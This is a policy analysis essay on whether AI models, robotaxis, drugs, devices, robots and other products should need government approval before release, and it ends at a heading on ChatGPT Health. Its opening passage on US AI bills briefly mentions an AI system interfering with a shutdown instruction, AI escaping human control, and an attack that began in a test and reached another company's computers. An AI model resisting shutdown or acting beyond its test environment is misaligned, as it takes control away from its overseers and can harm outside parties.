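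Officials might still be able to delay a release by requesting more material, since a developer that hasn't supplied it can't lawfully deploy. The bill could also lead to real licensing later, because the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. The lack of agreed outcomes would be an especially serious problem for the programme, because it would have to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which range from an AI escaping human control to a significant erosion of healthy labour markets.

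The FRONTIER Act creates a licence for the independent organizations that assess AI developers. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make a similar judgement, but an unfavourable assessment under the Act would not block release. The assessor would have to report at least every six months, so a developer could release a model between reports.

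If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This power could stop a model before release, but the burden of proof would be on the Secretary, not on the developer as it is under prior approval. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which might rule out some of the holds on releases that began in June 2026. The bill would also override much of California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

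The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later still. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. The incident could be ten deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended behaviour, or an AI system's interference with an instruction to shut it down. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and ended on another company's computers, so lawyers could argue over whether it would qualify. The bill would also do little about open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people run.

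Sanders referred to that attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some current models might already meet that definition. Companies would also have to pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who evaded the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

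Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", Common Dreams reported. A food truck usually needs a permit before it can serve anyone. It is unclear from the summary whether companies would likewise have to wait for the new agency's decision before releasing each model, or could release models during the review.

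## The view that approval is the wrong tool for both

In the food truck comparison, Casar assumes that the less regulated product should be regulated more like the other. Others think chatbots show how well a technology can develop without permits, and that governments should therefore demand fewer permits for cars and other machines.

The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should step in beforehand only if there is a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. He argued that society can deal with other problems as they appear, through lawsuits, recalls and existing laws. Thierer later joined the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that has applied this principle to driverless trucks.

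### The two errors of approval

An official who reviews a new product can err by approving a harmful one or by delaying a beneficial one. Either mistake can kill people, but the public usually notices only the first. If an approved robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the victim has a name and there is probably an investigation, but if a robotaxi still waiting for approval would have prevented a drunk driver's crash, nobody can tell which victim it would have saved.

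This gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Wu and Liu noticed it when their self-driving start-up applied for permits. Local authorities often take the blame when an innovative project goes wrong, so they try hard to reduce the risks first.

Suppose human drivers on certain routes kill ten people a year. A company wants to replace them with driverless cars that have an 80% chance of killing four people a year and a 20% chance of killing twenty. Approval would cut expected deaths from 10 to 7.2 a year. But an official will refuse approval if they consider a death from delay less than 72% as bad as a death caused by an approved car.

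The official could also require a year of testing to find out how dangerous the cars are. That would mean 2.8 more expected deaths in the first year, but from then on the official could allow the cars only if they were the safer kind, which would save 4.8 expected lives a year. If a year of normal service would reveal the same thing, approving the cars now and withdrawing them later if they do badly would be better still.

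This is a good argument for acting after release, but it holds only if officials can notice the problem and remove the product quickly, which they couldn't do with an open-weight model. The calculation also gives all lives equal weight, while defenders of driving permits give extra weight to bystanders who never accepted the risk.

### What stricter drug approval cost

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from delay is a 1973 study of drugs by the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1962 Congress had begun requiring companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

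Peltzman found that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs, which suggests that the missing drugs included useful ones. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

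A comparison of the years before and after a law can't easily separate its effects from other changes. Drug companies might have become more careful after thalidomide anyway, for example. More importantly, the FDA already reviewed drugs for safety before 1962, so Peltzman measured the effect of making approval stricter, not of having it at all. Under the older rules, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

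More recent evidence also favours faster approval. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He also pointed out that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to potentially unsafe ones that the FDA doesn't control. Similarly, people who can't take a robotaxi usually travel in a car with a human driver. But companies still had to test the 2020 vaccines in trials and get the FDA's permission, so the evidence supports speeding up approval rather than abolishing it.

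### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives would be lost by keeping automated cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. Their model covered how quickly the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. They ran it for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures.

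| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, though not always in the short term. One reason is the model's assumption that cars learn from driving, so wider use makes them safer sooner. In the early-release future, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, the delivery-vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

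Safety data from 2026 strengthen the case against long delays. An insurance industry study cited in the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Waymo itself estimates 94% fewer serious-injury collisions. These cars are much safer than those at the start of RAND's early-release scenario, so each mile of delay probably does more harm than RAND assumed. The data are less informative about deaths, which RAND counted, because fatal crashes are rare.

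RAND's assumption that cars would need wide use to improve looks weaker. Waymo's safety figures come from about 220 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, so at least one company has made its cars very safe without wide use. Other companies' cars may be much worse, and permits are partly a way to distinguish safe cars from unsafe ones.

The study is also weaker evidence against permits than it appears, because it estimates the harm of requiring cars to be nearly perfect, and California's permits don't require that. Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

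### Waymo's wait in California

Waymo's recent expansion is a more realistic example of the delay permits can cause, because it needed approval from two California agencies. The DMV approved new areas in November 2025, including Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The Public Utilities Commission approved service in the same areas nine months later, on 14 August 2026, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

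The gap was almost nine months, but the commission took about seven, because Waymo didn't apply to it until January. Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, who sees no real downside to the expansion, called this fairly rapid for the state's bureaucracy.

The delay probably led to very few deaths, because Waymo plans to expand gradually, starting with San Diego. If the wait prevented 10 million miles of driverless travel, even perfect cars would have had only about a one in eight chance of saving a life, since human drivers would cause about 0.12 deaths over that distance at the national average rate. Similar delays would lead to many more deaths if many states imposed them on much larger fleets.

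The wait may also have had some benefit. During those months, videos appeared to show Waymo's cars going out of control in freeway construction zones, and the company stopped its freeway service for six weeks while it worked on the software. The problem emerged while Waymo was serving a smaller area, although the company, not the commission, decided to stop the service.

Permits may also have slowed the spread of robotaxis less than critics of permits think. Texas required no state authorization until May 2026, yet Waymo opened to the public in Austin only in 2025, after San Francisco and Los Angeles. Technical difficulty and the cost of building a fleet probably mattered more.

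### How incumbents and unions can use permits

Critics of permits also worry that the cost of compliance protects established companies. Wu and Liu reported that regulatory work took 42% of their start-up's annual budget, compared with an average of 13% for software companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation tightened.

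But Wu and Liu didn't want to abolish the rules. They thought that without rules, companies might "go wild" and endanger the public and eventually the industry. They mainly wanted governments to standardize the process.

Permits also give opponents of a technology a way to try to block it. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that California used to be the only state that banned large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions feared for their members' jobs. The DMV lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. On 5 August the Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, asked a state court to repeal the new rules.

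The union's legal argument is about procedure. It claims that the DMV avoided a duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks and didn't properly weigh the risk to other road users (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Teamsters California (2026) presented the suit as a way to protect the public from dangerous trucks, but in the suit the union also calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs.

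Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), accepted that the procedural complaint may have merit. But he noted that the union wanted a return to the ban as well as the missing study. The DMV still issued the first testing permits a few days after the suit, to Aurora and Kodiak, which must both keep a safety driver behind the wheel.

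This is a fair example of people using an approval process to pursue aims other than safety. But abolishing permits wouldn't remove the pressure from unions, because they can also lobby legislatures. Some states are adopting laws that require a human driver, and such a law is worse for a robotaxi company than a slow permit.

### Whether governments could license AI

Opposition to AI licensing has had some influence in Washington. The June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models explicitly bars interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing, and the president had earlier withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to Koonin (2026).

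Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) raise the most detailed doubts in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examines whether governments could make various kinds of AI regulation work. Like Carpenter and Ezell, they see no easy way to set a standard for a product that has no fixed use and keeps changing. Car regulators, by contrast, can design crash tests to imitate common crashes.

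The number of models could also overwhelm an agency, because a rule meant for a few systems might soon cover many. Some developers would avoid the rule by working abroad. Those who stayed might gain too much influence over it. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licences in health care.

They also question whether models are the right thing to regulate. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory and materials as well as information, so it might be better to control laboratories and materials instead. To support this, they showed that Wikipedia contained much of the information about pandemics that students had obtained from chatbots. The students used chatbots from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

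Guha and colleagues accept that licensing can work. They cite studies that found service quality improved after states began licensing previously unregulated health care occupations. They also suggest that governments could first let companies test products under supervision, so that both learn what a licence should require.

Many of their objections apply much less to cars. A robotaxi has a defined task, and a company can't serve passengers in Los Angeles from an office abroad. Their work is a good reason to doubt that AI licensing would succeed, but it offers little support for abolishing driving permits.

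### Whether approval protects public trust

The best reply to this view is that a bad accident could set back a whole industry. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could halt automated driving and might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. If approval prevents such an accident, or reassures people afterwards, it could speed up adoption overall.

RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of when this would justify a delay. Suppose early release risks a backlash that ends automated driving permanently before it has saved anyone, while waiting until 2040 carries no such risk. Waiting saves more lives only if the chance of a backlash is above 47%, which seems much higher than the real chance. A short delay is easier to justify. If waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths, waiting one year leads to very roughly 26,000, so a one-year delay would be worthwhile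 if it reduced the chance of a backlash by at least about 2.4 percentage points.

Accidents seem to affect trust. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% soon after the Tempe death. But the industry survived both that accident and the failure of Cruise, a robotaxi company that had California permits when one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023. Uber later sold its self-driving unit, while Waymo kept expanding. So far, accidents have hurt the companies responsible much more than their competitors, and permits haven't reliably prevented accidents.

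It is less clear whether approval itself makes people trust a product. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argued that automated vehicles must at least match the safety people expect from ordinary cars, which depends on how the cars perform, regardless of who approves them. Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, noted that Waymo reports its own safety data and proposed a federal transparency framework to build trust. Reliable public data might achieve much of what supporters of approval want from a permit.

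More than a billion people use chatbots, which shows that people will adopt a useful product without official approval. But robotaxi companies also need the tolerance of people who never ride in their cars and can vote for politicians who promise to ban the cars.

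## Cases that separate danger, physical form and old statutes

Supporters of the current rules think that governments require approval for especially dangerous products. Another possible explanation is physical form, since officials are used to inspecting machines and have less experience with software. Or the difference may come from old statutes, so that a product needs approval only if an agency already had the power to require it.

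Danger, physical form and old statutes could each explain why robotaxis need approval and American chatbots don't. A robotaxi can kill a bystander, it is a machine, and states already licensed drivers. A chatbot usually harms people less directly, it isn't a machine, and no agency had power over its release. To find out which explanation is right, it is more useful to look at harmless products that need approval, dangerous ones that don't, and machines that nobody inspects.

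### Home robots

Humanoid robots for the home are now on sale in the United States. According to a product liability lawyer's article on Mondaq, the Chinese company Unitree sells its R1 for $4,900, and 1X, a company founded in Norway, charges $20,000, or $499 a month, for its NEO. NEO works by itself only 60–70% of the time. The rest of the time, a person in California wearing a headset controls it and can see into the buyer's home. 1X has a factory with capacity for 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

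Physical form does not decide which products need approval. AI-enabled consumer robots can topple onto someone or grip too hard, but Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, found that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for most household goods, had no mandatory standard for them.

The commission would struggle to impose one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that Congress created the commission in 1972 to deal with hazards mainly after products reach the market. Since 1981 it has generally had to defer to standards that industry writes, unless those standards wouldn't reduce the risk enough or companies are unlikely to follow them. By 2018 it had issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under its founding law. It usually has to hold a hearing before it can order a recall, so it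 prefers to negotiate.

Toys face stricter rules. In 2007 companies recalled millions of products, many of them toys from China, and the next year Congress required nearly all children's products to be tested by a laboratory that the CPSC accepts. The law therefore requires an outside test before sale for a toy robot made for young children, but not for a humanoid robot strong enough to lift a child.

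This case is less of a problem for the danger explanation because few homes have a humanoid robot yet, and the owners chose to buy one. Officials might reasonably wait to see whether the robots hurt anyone, although visiting children, like pedestrians near a robotaxi, have not agreed to the risk.

Robots made abroad do need federal approval, but for another reason. Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before sale. On 28 July 2026, the agency stopped authorizing new foreign-made mobile robots unless the Department of War finds that they don't pose an unacceptable risk to national security (FCC, 2026). Models already authorized can stay on sale.

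The security agencies behind the decision worried about spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers, according to the FCC's public notice (2026). These dangers are real but different from the danger of a robot falling on someone. A robot built in Shenzhen can't go on sale without this review, even though one of the same design built in California can. The FCC became involved because robots contain communications equipment and a 2019 law requires it to list equipment that security agencies consider too risky.

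The rule also helps American manufacturers. Evan Beard, who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, said his company had "advocated for exactly this kind of action" (Demaitre, 2026, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*). Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, doubted that import limits alone would create a competitive American industry, because years of restrictions on Chinese drones haven't produced one for consumer drones.

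### Machines that learn in Europe

The European Union will require an outside check for some robots under its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but six higher-risk categories need an outside assessor. Among these, the European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists familiar hazards, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated impact tools, and safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

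Suppose a robot learns only how to fold towels, and a fixed sensor stops its arm when the arm touches someone. The learning has no safety function, so the manufacturer can probably assess the robot itself. If the robot instead relies on a system that keeps learning to judge when a person is too close, an outside body has to assess that system, though not necessarily the rest of the robot.

This case best supports the danger explanation, because the EU singled out the part whose failure could hurt someone and whose behaviour is hard to predict, and did so before any well-known disaster. But older law also made this easier. EU machinery law has listed especially risky machines since 1989, so legislators could add learning systems to an existing list. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU laws cover, so the treatment of a humanoid robot may depend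 partly on whether it legally counts as an appliance.

### Small drones

Drones in the United States are more tightly regulated before use than home robots, mainly because they fly. Federal law defines aircraft broadly enough to include drones, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them. Since 2016, the agency's Part 107 rules have let people fly drones under 55 pounds for work without the design approval that an airliner needs. The pilot must pass a test and, unless the FAA grants a waiver, must keep the drone in sight and generally below 400 feet.

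These limits partly reflect danger, because a light drone flying low and in view is less likely to kill anyone than a heavy one flying over a city. Ingold recommends the FAA's approach as a model for robots. But danger doesn't explain very well why the rules for drones and robots differ. A photographer who sells pictures from a 300-gram drone needs a pilot certificate, while the owner of a humanoid robot weighing a hundred times as much needs none.

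For seven months in 2017, hobbyists in the US did not have to register their drones, although the drones were as dangerous as before and after. A federal appeals court struck down the FAA's registration requirement for hobbyists in May because a 2012 law barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement in December.

Since December 2025, new foreign-made drones have also needed a security exemption to get FCC authorization, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*.

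### Slot machines

A slot machine is very unlikely to injure anyone, but Nevada examines its software more closely than any American authority is required to examine a home robot's. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), the manufacturer needs a licence, and a casino can't offer a new machine until the state approves it or orders a casino trial, normally limited to 180 days. The state can demand two working models, which its laboratory may take apart. The laboratory writes an explanation of how the machine works, and the manufacturer must either certify under penalty of perjury that the explanation is correct or fix the mistakes in it.

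Gambling regulators mostly scrutinize the code that decides whether a player wins. A manufacturer needs written approval before changing that code, although an official can approve an emergency fix orally to prevent cheating or a malfunction. New graphics and sounds usually don't need approval. The same regulation covers online gambling systems, so the approval requirement doesn't depend on there being a physical machine.

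Nevada requires each available bet on a gambling machine to return, on average, at least 75% of the money wagered. Regulators of general-purpose models have no comparable number to check. Someone who makes a thousand $1 bets on a machine that returns exactly 75% will lose $250 on average. After one evening, that player couldn't reliably tell whether the machine was returning 75% or 65%. An official can check on the player's behalf, as with patients who can't check an insulin dose themselves.

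The harm from gambling software is only lost money, which in most industries the law leaves to lawsuits and consumer protection agencies. The regulation states that approval "does not constitute certification of the device's safety". Nevada began closely controlling gambling in the 1950s to keep out organized crime and protect its tax revenue. Modern gambling software needs approval largely because it falls under the system the state built for those purposes.

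Approval in Nevada can be relatively quick and flexible. A manufacturer can ask to put an unfinished machine in a casino for up to 270 days if the casino tells players it is a trial. A 2025 state law also provided for officials to approve new machines administratively, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025).

### Automated trading

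Trading software can do far more financial damage than a slot machine, but no American regulator has to approve it before a broker uses it. Instead, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires any broker with direct access to the market to maintain controls designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

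The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, almost two years before the best-known failure of this kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure at Knight, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 Knight was updating the software that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

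The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a large order into small ones and kept sending them until it had filled the large order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the old function. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched this function on.

On 1 August the eighth server processed 212 customer orders that carried that signal and had reached Knight before the market opened. It began sending small orders and didn't stop, because it had no working count. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

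Knight had chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

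Prior approval of the new code might well have missed the problem, because that code worked correctly on the other seven servers. A working limit would probably have stopped most of the loss, whatever had caused the orders. This favours rules that constrain what software can do while it runs, but only if someone makes sure the limits work, since Knight was already legally required to have them.

The episode also weakens the case for relying on liability. Knight lost its own money, so it already had as strong a financial reason to be careful as a court could have given it. It still had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the update.

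Gambling software needs approval before release, but trading software does not. Danger alone can't explain this difference, because trading software is more dangerous than a slot machine. Physical form explains why trading software needs no approval, but by the same reasoning gambling software wouldn't need it either. Old law explains both outcomes. The SEC has regulated brokers since the 1930s, so it made brokers responsible for trading software rather than the people who write it.

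### Chatbots in China

China has required security assessments and filing for public generative AI services since August 2023. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that officials turned filing into licensing by withholding approval until a model's safety and politics satisfied them. Loesel opposes government review of American models and cites China as a warning, but his description of the filing system matches how it works in practice.

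A company first tests its training data and its model's answers. It sends the results, its test questions and a list of the keywords it blocks to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The provincial office reviews the documents and can test the service itself, then passes the application to the national regulator. If the regulator accepts the filing, it issues a number that the company must display. A company that builds its service on a model that already has a filing can usually go through a simpler local registration. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services, and it has accepted many more since.

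The tests come from a technical standard that China published in 2024 and later turned into a national standard. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern what the government calls core socialist values, including content that might incite subversion or harm national unity. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, such as privacy.

To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political.

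This partly answers the objection that officials have no definite standard for a general-purpose model, since they can have one if they mostly want to control what the model says. The Chinese tests would reveal much less about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would hack another company's computers.

The filing rule also doesn't apply to a company that uses a model only internally, however capable the model is. This exemption suits a regulator of public content much better than one concerned with the most dangerous abilities. The Cyberspace Administration already supervised online content and in 2022 had begun requiring some internet platforms to register their algorithms. It could therefore extend a familiar process to chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release.

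### How the agencies got their powers

An explanation based on old statutes must also account for why legislators passed them. For American drugs and medical devices, they usually did so in response to a disaster.

In 1937 the FDA had no power to keep an untested drug off the market. It seized the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide for having a false label, because "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol and it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for seizing it. Even under the 1938 law that followed, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

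Congress ended that default in 1962, after thalidomide, and required the FDA's explicit approval. The law also required evidence that drugs work, which would not have stopped thalidomide, an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had designed the bill partly for other purposes. He had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because of high prices, and his bill was struggling until the thalidomide scandal won it enough votes to pass.

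Medical devices stayed outside this system for another 14 years. In 1971 the A. H. Robins company began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. About two million American women used it before sales stopped in 1974, and it caused serious infections, miscarriages and several deaths. The Shield didn't need FDA approval because Robins sold it as a device. Contraceptive devices that worked by releasing copper were also placed in the womb, but they needed approval because the FDA treated them as drugs. In 1976 Congress gave the FDA power to review devices before sale.

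Cars show that the number of deaths doesn't determine how strict a law will be. About 47,000 people died on American roads in 1965, or nearly 130 a day, which is more than the elixir killed in total. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had persuaded many people that car design was partly to blame. But the 1966 vehicle safety law let manufacturers certify their own cars and made them notify owners of defects.

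Congress probably had practical reasons to avoid prior approval. Americans already depended on tens of millions of cars, and manufacturers changed their models every year. European governments faced the same difficulties but chose type approval for much the same product, so neither danger nor physical form can explain the difference.

### How well each explanation does

| Case | Rule | Danger | Physical form | Old statutes |
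|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-made home robot | No safety approval | Unclear | Fails | Fits |
| New foreign-made robot in the US | Security approval | Partly fits | Fails | Fits |
| Small drone used for work in the US | Pilot certificate, no design approval | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits |
| Learning safety system in an EU machine | Outside assessment from 2027 | Fits | Partly fits | Fits |
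| Gambling software in Nevada | State approval | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| Automated trading in the US | Duties on brokers, no approval | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| Public chatbot in China | Filing that works like approval | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| US drugs in 1938, devices in 1976 | New approval powers | Partly fits | Fails | Fails |
| New cars in the US and Europe | Self-certification in one, approval in the other | Fails | Fails | Partly fits |

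Counting unfair odds and political speech as dangers would make the danger explanation fit those cases, but it would also predict approval requirements for almost anything a government dislikes. The explanation would then no longer show why so few products need approval.

Old statutes explain these cases best, though partly because the test is easy. An agency can't lawfully require approval without the legal power to do so, so any lawful approval rule will fit some statute. People could also have used the laws already in force to predict what would happen to home robots, drones and Chinese chatbots when they arrived, which is stronger evidence. The explanation fails when legislators create a new power, as they did in 1938 and 1976. Danger matters more in those cases, but a sudden group of victims linked to one product seems to matter more than the total number of deaths.

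The United States had no approval rule for chatbots in 2022, but that is weak evidence that anyone had judged them safe enough, because no agency had the power to decide. If drugs are a guide, one disaster traceable to a particular model would do more to bring about an approval rule than a larger number of scattered deaths. Congress might then pass whichever AI bill was closest to ready, even if that bill would not have prevented the disaster.

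## Medical devices and chatbots that give medical advice

Whether health software needs FDA authorization before sale depends more on the purpose its maker offers it for than on what it can do, so similar products can be treated very differently. UpDoc, an app that talks to people with diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take, needed clearance, while ChatGPT Health, which talks to people about their medical records, launched without it.

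### Intended use

By statute, a medical device is an article intended for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function. Software can qualify, and most disputes about software concern the word "intended".

The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device by looking at the maker's objective intent. Labels and advertisements are the usual evidence, but the agency can also consider the product's design, the circumstances of its sale and the maker's knowledge of how people use it. A pulse sensor sold to joggers probably isn't a medical device. If the company advertises the same sensor for detecting heart disease, it is one, even if the code is unchanged.

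In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded five kinds of software: those for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, the storage or display of medical data, and some advice for health professionals. Advice software is excluded only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. For example, a doctor who sees which guideline and blood test led a program to suggest a drug can disagree with the suggestion. The exclusion doesn't cover advice for patients, who usually can't check it in the same way.

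The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Under its revised guidance on decision support, it still considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But it no longer plans to require authorization just because software recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Its revised guidance on wellness products lets some wearables estimate blood pressure without review, if their makers offer the estimates only for general wellness. Neither change explicitly exempts chatbots that advise patients.

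### Three routes to market

Unless the FDA has exempted that type of device, the maker usually takes one of three routes to market. The most common is the 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI-enabled devices have been cleared this way, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

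If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which must show that the device is safe and effective under suitable controls. If the FDA agrees, makers of later devices can use this one as a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

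Frequent updates are difficult under all three routes, because a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these submissions. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without submitting again. The FDA authorized the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

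### How UpDoc got clearance

UpDoc's maker applied on 29 September 2025, and the FDA cleared the app 85 days later, on 23 December, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The company did not announce the clearance until 25 June 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits the app to adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription for it. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and whether they took their medication, by typing or talking. The software then works out the next instruction from the clinician's settings.

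Suppose the clinician tells the app to add two units whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL, up to a maximum of 40 units. A patient on 20 units reports 150, 160 and 155. The average is 155, so the new dose is 22 units. The dose will be the same however the patient phrases the report, as long as the app records the numbers correctly. An examiner can test the rule with readings just above and below 130, and can check that nothing a patient types raises the dose above 40 units.

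The language model seems to handle only the conversation. The FDA's summary doesn't mention a language model, but it separates a "Conversation Service" from a "Clinical Service". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, found a similar division in UpDoc's patents.

The company behind UpDoc describes it as the first medical device software with a language model that talks to patients. But in September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI. These statements could both be true if the FDA doesn't count a device as enabled by generative AI when its dosing works without it.

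The review relied heavily on comparing the app with its predicate, d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing system with the same intended use. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead supplied software tests, an analysis of possible hazards, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without making dangerous mistakes. The FDA classified the app under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, which it also applies to drug-dose calculators.

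The approved change plan lists five kinds of change. Among other things, the company can change the maximum dose that clinicians may set, add new insulins, translate the app, accept data from other devices, and add dosing based on the carbohydrates in a meal. Each change must pass every test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. A version in which the language model chose the dose would fall outside the plan, so the company would almost certainly have to return to the FDA.

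### Why ChatGPT Health launched without clearance

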